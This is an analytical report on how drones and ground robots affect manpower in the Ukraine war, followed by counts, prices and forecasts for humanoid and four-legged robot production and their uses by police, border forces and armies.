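Jajcay's statistics show how 12 drones could produce one casualty. Three would fail before takeoff and five would miss or fail later. About four would hit, but many of those would strike vehicles, equipment, or positions where a mortar had already killed the occupants. At $300 to $400 each, the 12 drones would cost $3,600 to $4,800.

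Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, puts the cost much lower, at $918 for each Russian soldier killed or disabled, according to RBC-Ukraine. That would buy only two or three FPV drones. His units may rely heavily on reusable drones, which drop munitions that cost less than $100, or he may attribute much of the spending to other targets.

### The people behind the drones

Flying one FPV drone takes at least two people, an operator who pilots it and a navigator who follows the target on other video feeds and gives directions. The navigator is needed because the cheapest models have no compass or satellite positioning. The supervision ratio k from the first section is therefore about one half. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls FPV drones "manpower-intensive" and notes that only a few models can fly in swarms. The standard Ukrainian course for pilots lasts about five weeks,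 but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job, and he thought it took months to become highly proficient.

The Unmanned Systems Forces made up 2.2% of Ukraine's military personnel in January 2026, according to Adevărul's *Premieră pe câmpul de luptă* (2026), and 2.5% by June. If the armed forces have between 800,000 and a million members, 2.2% is about 20,000 people. A force of that size would have flown about one sortie a day for every five members during the 100 days it logged in 2025. The other members presumably do jobs such as preparing explosives, repairing equipment, driving, planning and analysing video.

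Ordinary brigades have their own drone companies. I know of no public count of their crews, but the number can be estimated.

In December 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces claimed to have caused about 13,000 of the 33,000 casualties from drones. If drone crews in the brigades caused as many casualties per person, all drone units made up 5 to 6% of the armed forces, or roughly 45,000 to 55,000 people. If the brigade crews were less effective, the total was higher.

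Russia's drone force is larger and growing quickly, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It had 80,000 people in January 2026, with plans for 165,500 during the year and almost 210,000 by 2030 (Interfax-Ukraine). It had 101,000 in April (Kyiv Independent, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026) and 114,000 by early May (Buderatskyi and Protz, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*, 2026). For comparison, Kabachynskyi puts Russia's whole force in Ukraine at just over 700,000. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service confirms in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* that Russia is adding drone units to every service, and describes this as part of building a "mass army".

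These plans suggest that Russia does not expect each person to control many more drones. The drone force would double, while by Ukraine's figures Russian FPV output would less than double, from about 4 million in 2025 to a planned 7.3 million in 2026. That works out to 50 drones a year per person at the start of 2026 and 44 under the plan. The comparison is loose, because these troops also fly other drones and some of them may have transferred from existing drone teams.

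Supply and repair require more people, whom neither total necessarily includes. Some of them rework drones that arrive unfit for use. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, studied some of Ukraine's most effective units for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body. He found that an attacking company with its drones, artillery, jammers and engineers probably needs the support of a whole battalion, which normally contains several companies.

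Ukraine's experience so far fits Layton's warning that a robot-heavy force would need many more skilled technicians better than it fits military writers' expectation that robots would shrink armies. Layton's essay *Our New Model Robot Armies*, from about 2018, gave that warning and also quoted a forecast that by 2030 a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers could become 250 to 300 soldiers with several thousand robots.

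### Supply and evacuation by ground robot

Ground robots have taken over a soldier's task more clearly than FPV drones have. Russian drones make it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so Ukrainian units use robots to take supplies in and bring the wounded out. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day, most of them simple supply runs.

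Growth before January is harder to judge. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported almost 2,100 ground-robot missions for December 2025, less than a third of the January count. Units receive points for these missions too, and part of the increase may reflect better recording or a different definition of a mission.

Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026 by July, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) gives 25,000 for the first half of the year and a production target of 50,000 by December. Both totals count orders, not deliveries. By June, units had received 1,028 robots through one of the military's online marketplaces, at an average price of about 474,000 hryvnias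 ($11,000), or about the price of 30 FPV drones.

The mission count suggests that far fewer robots are in working order than were ordered, or that most are idle most of the time. If 10,000 were in working order in October, they made only about three trips each on average.

Each robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms. If a soldier on foot can carry 25 kilograms of supplies, one robot trip replaces about ten soldiers' trips across ground exposed to drone attack. The saving in labour is smaller, because a person still drives the robot remotely from the brigade's rear. Watling found that drivers can cope with a two-second video delay at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, whereas an FPV pilot would probably crash. Repair teams are also needed, and they dig in closer to the front. Robots probably need more people per tonne moved than the lorries that supplied the front before drones made the roads too dangerous.

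Artan, a special operations unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, reported that its robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. The supplies would make about 164 loads of 250 kilograms, or fewer than two a day. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) points out that Artan did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made, so nobody outside the unit can work out how often the robots failed.

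### Positions and prisoners

Zelensky said on 13 April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. In early May, National Guard troops near Kupiansk reportedly cleared a fortified position in the same way. News Anyway repeats both claims and mentions several cases of Russian soldiers surrendering to robots. It does not say how many people controlled the machines, how many Russians defended the positions, or how long Ukraine held them.

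These cases show that machines can sometimes force armed people to leave or surrender, which is coercion. They are weaker evidence that machines can hold ground. In the attacks that Watling describes, fresh infantry move in after the assault and dig new positions, while drones and robots bring them building materials. Artan's robots transported captured soldiers, but people still had to receive and guard them at Ukrainian lines.

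### Automated terminal guidance

Some drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen a target. The software recognises the target in the camera image and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. OSW reported in 2025 that poor video often prevented reliable tracking, and that the software could not yet aim for a particular weak point on a tank. A Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that his pilots would use the software only against certain targets if they could keep their video feed. It worked best on radars, antennas and other objects with a regular outline.

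That evidence is more than a year old, and Molloy describes faster progress since. But even with perfect terminal guidance, someone would still have to launch the drone, fly it to the area and choose the target. If such guidance had saved every drone that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. The team could then have scored the same number of hits with about 30% fewer sorties. That would help an army short of pilots, but it is far from the change Russell had in mind, in which a few people launch a million weapons.

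### Whether a smaller army can hold the front

Drones have probably let Ukraine defend its front with fewer soldiers than it would otherwise need. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that previously required dozens of soldiers in trenches. Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces. According to UNITED24 Media (2026), Brovdi has proposed moving more people back from direct combat because Ukraine cannot expect to mobilise enough people.

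Brovdi also says that his troops, who make up 2.5% of the armed forces, caused about a third of Russian losses over a year. Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this. Even if the figure is correct, it does not mean that one drone soldier can replace 13 others, because drone crews get full credit for losses that other soldiers helped cause. Infantry positions force Russian attackers to cross open ground, and other units find targets, jam enemy drones and bring supplies.

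There is better evidence that Ukraine still needs infantry. "Ultimately, the infantry hold ground", Watling writes. Drones fly poorly or not at all in fog, heavy rain and strong wind, and Russia often waits for such weather to attack. It also sends groups of two to five soldiers through gaps between Ukrainian positions. This is easier when the lines are thinly held, which Watling blames on Ukraine's shortage of recruits. Once Russian soldiers or drones threaten Ukraine's drone pilots, the pilots have to move back, and fewer of their drones can reach the enemy.

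Even with millions of drones, the Ukrainian government still needs people who can refuse to serve. In October, Kullab's *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026) reported that some units were at half strength and that Ukraine lacked the forces to exploit the advantages its drones had created. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk told Kullab that "we barely have enough to hold the sector we currently have". The defence minister had said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Nemcsak az oroszokkal nem bír Zelenszkij* (2026). The absent soldiers alone would outnumber the estimated drone crews by about four to one.

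Russia has not needed fewer soldiers either. According to the Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Adevărul cites, it met its 2025 target of 403,000 recruits, or about 34,000 a month. Recruitment roughly matched its estimated losses for the year. Ukrainian leaders disagree about whether Russia's force in Ukraine has since grown or shrunk. Zelensky said in March 2026 that it was still growing, while Brovdi said in May that losses had exceeded reinforcements for five months in a row.

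Drones may save manpower even though Ukraine remains short of soldiers, because it might need far more people without them. Both sides have drones, and Russia has copied many Ukrainian methods, so each army has had to use part of what it gained to counter the other. An army with drones might save much more manpower against an opponent without them, but the war offers little evidence of this because neither side has been without drones for long.

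## Humanoid and four-legged robots: how many are made, and for what

Drones can kill soldiers or frighten them out of a trench, but they cannot search a house or lead a prisoner to a cell. Robots with arms and legs might eventually do that work, but companies make far fewer of them than drones. Companies worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ukraine alone built about 40 times as many drones that year.

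### Counts of humanoids in 2025

The main estimates for humanoid robots in 2025 range from about 13,000 to nearly 19,000. Omdia, a British market research firm, counted 13,317 shipments, according to All About Industries. IDC, another market research firm, counted about 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026), and the Swiss bank UBS counted about 18,600, according to Wallstreetcn's *UBS* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure in between.

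| Who counted | What they counted | World | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Shipments | 13,317 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Counterpoint | Installations | 16,000 | – | – | – |
| Epoch AI | Output | 16,000 | – | – | – |
| IDC | Shipments | 18,000 | 5,200 | About 5,000 | 7,800 |
| UBS | Shipments | 18,600 | About 5,000 | About 5,000 | 8,600 |

The three shipment counts nearly agree on the two largest makers, AgiBot in Shanghai and Unitree in Hangzhou. UBS's total is 5,300 higher than Omdia's, and nearly nine-tenths of that difference comes from other makers. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, according to government figures in Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026). If 40 small firms sold 100 robots each, a count that left them out would be 4,000 too low.

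The counts also depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, not counting two-armed robots on wheels, which AgiBot includes in its totals. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* reports that 1,412 of the first 5,000 robots AgiBot made belonged to its wheeled G series. Without those, AgiBot had made fewer than 3,600 robots since its founding, which would make Unitree the largest maker of humanoids with legs.

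The count depends even more on which sizes of robot are included. UBTECH, a company in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. It defines these as robots over 160 centimetres tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. It also sold over 12,700 smaller ones, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Adding the smaller ones would nearly double Omdia's total.

Omdia's figure for Unitree was 1,300 lower than the company's own. The higher figure is probably right, because it also appears in a May 2026 report by the Shanghai industry office of Japan's Aichi Prefecture. That report drew partly on Unitree's share prospectus, and a company that misstates its sales in a prospectus risks legal trouble. By June, Chan was citing an Omdia figure of over 5,000. Unitree also said it built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, or 1,000 more than it shipped, so output and shipments can differ by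 about 15% even at one company.

Estimates can also differ because some count installations and others count deliveries to customers. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of the 2025 market, or just under 800 robots, while Omdia put Tesla's shipments at 500 or fewer. Tesla tests its Optimus robots in its own car factories, so a count of installations may include robots that a count of deliveries omits.

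### Shipments in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted 19,100. Both firms rank the same five makers in the same order, according to a Forbes article excerpted by Counterpoint Research. For the third quarter, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000, as reported in December in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The table's unit numbers for that quarter are each company's share multiplied by 16,000.

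| Maker | First half, Counterpoint | First half, Smart Analytics Global | Third quarter, Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 (43%) | 8,400 (44%) | 4,600 (28.8%) |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 (31%) | 5,900 (31%) | 4,200 (26.1%) |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 (4.4%) | – | 3,200 (19.8%) |
| Galbot | Over 1,100 (5%) | – | 800 (5.0%) |
| Leju | 650 (2.9%) | – | Not in the top five |
| Booster Robotics | Not in the top five | – | 850 (5.3%) |
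| World | Over 22,000 | 19,100 | Over 16,000 |

Shipments rose by about 5,000 in the third quarter, from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half. UBTECH accounted for more than half of the increase. Its sales rose from about 500 a quarter to 3,200, partly because it had introduced a line of lifelike robots that greet visitors, guide them round exhibitions and staff reception desks. AgiBot's quarterly shipments fell slightly.

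A Chinese industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, gives a far higher count than the other sources. It claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), but it may have included small educational models and toys. AgiBot's own production figure fits the lower counts better. The company said in October that it had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia's figure for AgiBot in 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,500. This check covers only one maker, and it isn't fully independent because research firms probably rely partly on what companies tell them.

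The world probably had fewer than 60,000 humanoids in working order in the autumn of 2026. Counterpoint's totals come to about 54,000 from January 2025 to September 2026, and IDC's growth rate implies only about 3,000 in 2024. The working number may have been well below 60,000, because some of those robots have broken down or sit unused.

### American makers

American companies ship few humanoids. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025 by Omdia's count, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Together they shipped at most 1,500, less than a third of AgiBot's total. Tesla had aimed for several thousand.

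The gap widened further in the first half of 2026, when Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), which uses Smart Analytics Global's data. All makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 robots, about as many as AgiBot shipped every 12 days. The United States has since banned imports of Chinese humanoids, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026). American agencies that want humanoids in quantity will therefore have to wait for domestic factories to expand.

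### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global appear to contradict each other about how buyers use the robots. Counterpoint says entertainment, research and producing training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier.

Both can be right because some entertainment robots are also commercial, such as a dancing robot that a company rents out for a shopping-centre opening. In Counterpoint's breakdown, service and guidance take 19% of shipments, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%, which leaves 63% for entertainment, research and data. Smart Analytics Global would reach 70% if it classed the first three categories and just over half of that 63% as commercial.

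News reports of its data don't say which uses it counted as commercial, but other analysts use the word this broadly. In Zhang's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*, Phyllis Wang, who covers Chinese industry for UBS, gave entertainment as an example of a commercial use. She said most of the robots shipped in 2025 went to such uses, to research or to data collection, and relatively few to factories. IDC goes further and lists scientific research and data collection among six "commercial" uses, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

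Much of UBTECH's humanoid robot business comes from data collection centres, which buy robots mainly to make future robots more useful. The robots repeat tasks, and engineers train software on the recordings. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) describes a contract worth 126 million yuan ($17 million) to equip a data collection and testing centre in Guangxi, a region in southern China. Another centre, in the Guangxi city of Fangchenggang, was the main part of a contract worth 264 million yuan, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*. The two contracts make up about a third of the 1.1 billion yuan in orders that UBTECH had received for its Walker robots by November 2025.

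The Chinese state is a major customer. Morgan Stanley, as cited by Chan, found that Chinese orders in 2025 were worth more than 2 billion yuan, and that many came from state-owned companies, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. In April 2026 the national grid operator, State Grid, planned to buy about 8,500 robots, including 500 humanoids to work on live power lines at about 5 million yuan ($734,000) each. Zhang gives a budget of 25 billion yuan for those humanoids, but that is ten times what they would cost at that price, so the total is probably a misprint.

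About 4,000 humanoids went to manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026, judging by Counterpoint's estimates of each sector's share of shipments. Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public. AgiBot, for example, expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

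Counterpoint has no separate category for security, police or military use. Any robots sold for those purposes are presumably either included in the 19% for service and guidance, along with robot receptionists and tour guides, or too few to list.

### Price, running time and reliability

Prices vary so widely that an average tells a police force little about what it would pay.

| Robot | Price |
|---|---|
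| Cheapest quadrupeds | About $1,600 |
| Cheapest humanoids in China | Under $6,000 |
| Average humanoid in 2025, from IDC's revenue and shipments | $24,400 |
| Basic full-size humanoid from EngineAI, a Shenzhen startup | $26,600 |
| Average humanoid in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley | $46,000 |
| MATRIX-3 from Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup | $99,000 |
| Average full-size UBTECH humanoid in 2025 | $109,000 |

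The UBTECH price is the company's revenue from full-size humanoids, given as $118 million in Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), divided by the number sold. IDC's average is much lower because most of the robots are small. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. Counterpoint says small models, above all AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1, still dominate sales for entertainment and research. Morgan Stanley's average probably gives more weight to larger models.

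Humanoid prices are falling quickly. Unitree's average price for a humanoid dropped by about 70% between 2023 and 2025, according to the Aichi report, and it has almost certainly dropped further, because the company's shipments have grown much faster than its revenue. Counterpoint's figures imply that Unitree shipped about 11,200 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, twice as many as in the whole of 2025. Its revenue over the same nine months, including sales of quadrupeds, was 1.82 billion yuan, only 6% more than in the whole of 2025. Even so, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute cited by Chan, considers Chinese humanoids "far too expensive for widespread deployment".

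Most humanoids run for only two to three hours on a full charge, according to Wang Chuang, a senior vice president at AgiBot cited in the Aichi report. An eight-hour patrol would take three or four charges. A robot that worked for two and a half hours and then charged for two could be on duty for at most 56% of the day, and less after repairs and travel. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery, which would remove most of the waiting if its owner bought spare batteries and charging stations.

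There is little public evidence on how reliable humanoids are, and some of it comes from a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026, which about 300 of them entered. The winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record and more than three times as fast as the previous year's winner. About 45% of the robots finished. The race shows that the best machine can perform far better than the typical one, but the teams had a mapped course, so the result is a poor guide to how robots would cope with a crowd.

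Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told Chan that humanoids remain fragile and depend on highly structured surroundings. Wang of UBS compared them to self-driving cars at level three of five, able to do a defined set of tasks under supervision. A company in Beijing that rents out a cleaning robot sends a human cleaner with it.

Wang suggests watching whether industrial customers place repeat orders. A factory that has used ten robots for a year knows how often they broke down, and if it buys a hundred more, it probably found them useful despite the breakdowns. She does not think a shortage of factories or parts is holding the industry back, because production could rise fast once the robots do what customers need. Matrix Robotics, for example, had made a few hundred robots by June and had about 1,000 orders, but said it could deliver 5,000 within the year if customers wanted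 them.

### Quadrupeds

Quadrupeds are a more established business than humanoids. Denain and Rivière attribute the growth in quadruped production to inspection, security and surveillance, whereas most demand for humanoids comes from research and marketing. Unitree has about 40% of the quadruped market, or roughly 32,000 of the 81,000 made in 2025. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics, the American company that pioneered these robots, by more than 90%.

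Denain and Rivière do not say how many quadrupeds go to each use. If only a fifth of those made in 2025 did security or surveillance work, that would be about 16,000 machines, as many as all the humanoids made that year. In that case, counting only humanoids would miss much of the security work robots already do.

A four-legged robot on patrol carries a camera and other sensors along a route and alerts a person when something looks wrong. It can reduce the number of guards on patrol, but someone still has to respond to the alert. Ordinary models have no arms, so they cannot search or handcuff anyone. In a Reuters investigation republished by The Indian Express as *From dance floor to war*, Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research says that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper than humanoids for reconnaissance and supply, and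 easier to deploy in large numbers.

### Police and border forces

News reports often describe a sales pitch, a trial and a working patrol in much the same terms. The table separates them.

| Where | Machines | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bantian, a district of Shenzhen | Humanoids, robot dogs, wheeled robots, drones and patrol vehicles | Not published | In use alongside officers, September 2026 |
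| Wuhu and Hangzhou, China | Humanoid traffic robots | Not published | Trials or regular use |
| United States | Security robots of several kinds | At least 21 systems in ten years | Deployed at some point |
| Fangchenggang, near China's border with Vietnam | UBTECH Walker S2 humanoids | Not published, at most about 350 | Contract for a pilot, 2025 |
| A police centre reported on in Argentina | One quadruped and one humanoid | 2 | Trial, September 2026 |
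| US border with Mexico | Phantom humanoids | 0 | Demonstration to officials |
| Singapore | Humanoids | Not published | Planned for 2028 |

China has gone furthest in using robots for police work. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) describes a robot police station in Bantian, whose humanoids walk through shopping areas with officers, film the surroundings and help with routine tasks. Traffic robots in other cities direct vehicles with gestures, identify some violations and give spoken warnings. The authorities say the robots will free officers for urgent cases by taking over repetitive work, and will not replace them.

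Much of this account comes from social media posts and Chinese state media, so claims that the robots detect suspicious behaviour on their own need independent testing. One of the Bantian humanoids is about 1.38 metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms, roughly the size of a ten-year-old child. It can watch and warn people, but most adults could push it over.

The Fangchenggang contract is widely known as a purchase of border robots. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the robots will guide travellers, manage crowds, patrol and carry goods at border crossings. KrASIA describes the contract as a data collection and testing centre plus an AI education project. Both descriptions may be accurate if the centre tests its robots at the border. At UBTECH's average price, the contract's full value would buy about 350 full-size humanoids, but the actual number must be lower if the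 money also pays for the centre and the education project. Any robots that stay in the centre do no border work.

In the United States, the robotics company Foundation demonstrated its Phantom humanoid to officials of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), hoping that it would patrol the border with Mexico. A DHS spokesperson said that the department had no pilot or active contract with the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), although the headline of Wilkins's *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (2026) suggests an eager buyer. Foundation plans for the robots to spot people crossing and alert human agents, who would make the arrests. According to La Jornada's *Robots humanoides podrían empezar a patrullar la frontera sur de EE.UU*, the present model is not weatherproof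 enough for that. The company has promised a sturdier one.

The United States has made only modest use of simpler security robots. The news outlet Proof News found that at least 21 systems had gone into use across the country over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). A system may include several robots, so the number of robots may be higher, but 21 systems is few for a country with thousands of police departments.

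The other two cases are at an earlier stage. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that a police centre tested two Chinese robots for surveillance and judged them not ready for public streets, because they relied on basic routines and movements programmed at the factory. CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026) reports that Singapore has set a target of using humanoids to help police with dangerous tasks and to work in prisons by 2028.

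### Armies

Armies are studying humanoids but have bought very few. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents, and found no evidence that an operational unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had an armed humanoid. In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for a single humanoid, including installation and training, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone won the contract. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000, enough to buy about 12 humanoids at IDC's average price, for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids.

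Chinese plans are more ambitious than these purchases. In August 2025, researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on an occupied building. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, would join two teams of soldiers to clear the building room by room. The researchers expected suitable equipment within five to ten years. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that widespread use would require technical breakthroughs, lower costs and industrial-scale production. China's civilian industry already has the beginnings of such production.

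Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, says its full-size Fuxi humanoid can stand guard, patrol and scout. Operators can also control it remotely, so it does not have to rely on software for every decision. If each robot needs its own operator, remote control keeps a sentry out of danger but does not reduce the number of people needed.

The American effort is also small. Wilkins reports that Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, whose army was receiving thousands of ground robots. The US Army opened a competition in 2025 for humanoids that could scout, clear obstacles, handle hazardous materials and fight in cities. Up to ten finalists were due to test their machines with military experts in 2026, and the Army offered as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. That would buy 3,000 to 4,000 FPV drones at Ukrainian prices.

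## How fast robot production could grow

According to Counterpoint, humanoid makers shipped as many robots in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. How long such growth can last depends on whether buyers find work for the robots, how quickly companies can build factories, and the supply of a few precision parts, especially the gears in the joints.

### Forecasts for 2026

Early forecasts for 2026 were too low. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted in April that Chinese output would grow by up to 94%. Even from a base of 20,000 robots, a high estimate for 2025, that growth would bring output to no more than 39,000. Makers worldwide had already shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint's figures in IT之家, and nearly all were Chinese. TrendForce also expected AgiBot and Unitree to account for nearly 80% of shipments,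 but their share over those nine months was about two-thirds because other makers grew faster.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reported on 1 July in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 worldwide, according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online, and China's industry ministry expects more than 100,000 from China alone. The last column of the table uses Counterpoint's count to show how many more robots would have to ship between October and December for each forecast to come true.

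| Who | Forecast for 2026 | What it counts | Needed in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, earlier | 28,000 | Shipments, China | None |
| TrendForce | Up to 39,000 (calculated) | Output, China | About 2,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, July | 50,000 | Shipments, China | About 13,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 60,000 | Shipments, world | About 22,000 |
| Industry ministry | Over 100,000 | Output, China | About 63,000 |

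Makers shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter, so Morgan Stanley's July figure looks about right or slightly low. For Smart Analytics Global's forecast to be right, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be nearly 40% higher than third-quarter shipments. The firm counts fewer robots than Counterpoint, and by its own count, shipments in the second half would have to be more than double those in the first.

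The ministry's forecast is harder to judge. Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) attributes it to Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director in the ministry's science and technology department, who gave it on 7 July. His colleague Wei Wei repeated it on 19 October and said that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June, according to China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* treats the 40,000 as output in the first half of 2026 alone, which is about twice what the research firms counted. It could instead be the total for all years, since IDC's 18,000 for 2025 and Counterpoint's 22,000 for the first half of 2026 add up to 40,000. But then Chinese factories would have to make about 80,000 robots in the second half of 2026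 to meet the forecast. More likely, the ministry uses a wider definition of a humanoid than the research firms do, as the Chinese industry body that also counted over 40,000 may have done.

Assembly capacity does not limit shipments. Leju and the manufacturer Dongfang Jinggong opened an automated line that can make more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that the line has made a robot every 30 minutes since the end of March. At 10,000 a year, it would make 2,500 robots in three months. Counterpoint puts Leju's shipments at 650 for the entire first half, so either the line stood idle most of the time or its robots went into storage.

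UBTECH's planned capacity also exceeds its delivery targets. In March it announced plans for a capacity of 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). Its delivery targets for the year were about 4,000 industrial and commercial robots and up to 2,000 household robots, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. By December it had raised the target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000, still half the planned capacity.

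Makers are expanding ahead of demand. In a November report summarized by Mint, Morgan Stanley expects only small-scale commercial use in selected tasks in 2027, but thinks spending on training data and trials can bring hardware orders before then. Heute reports that Chinese regulators have warned of an overheated market.

### Forecasts for 2030

Smart Analytics Global expects worldwide humanoid robot shipments to reach half a million by 2030. That would be growth of about 70% a year from its figure of 60,000 for 2026, far slower than in 2026 itself, when shipments probably more than tripled.

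J.P. Morgan expects American factories to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. If both forecasts were right, the United States would make 60 to 80% of the world's humanoids in 2030, even though all countries outside China together shipped less than 3% in the first half of 2026. That is hard to believe, so J.P. Morgan is either too optimistic about the United States or expects a much larger world market.

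The American forecast depends heavily on Tesla. J.P. Morgan lists Tesla, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Figure AI and Apptronik as the main American makers, and says most of the other four are aiming for 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year. If those four each made 30,000, Tesla would still have to make at least 180,000 to meet the forecast.

### Tesla's record

Analysts have consistently underestimated the Chinese makers, and Tesla has just as often missed the targets for its humanoid, Optimus. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted 5,000 robots for 2025, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*.

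| When | What Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 ended | 5,000 robots in 2025 | At most 500 shipped, by Omdia's count |
| October 2025 | A new version on show by March 2026 | Not yet shown in October 2026 |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of the equipment in place by October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Production from late July or August | Tesla announced the start in October |
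| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | – |

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports the October 2025 promises, and Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports the April one. In April Musk also called output for 2026 "literally impossible to predict".

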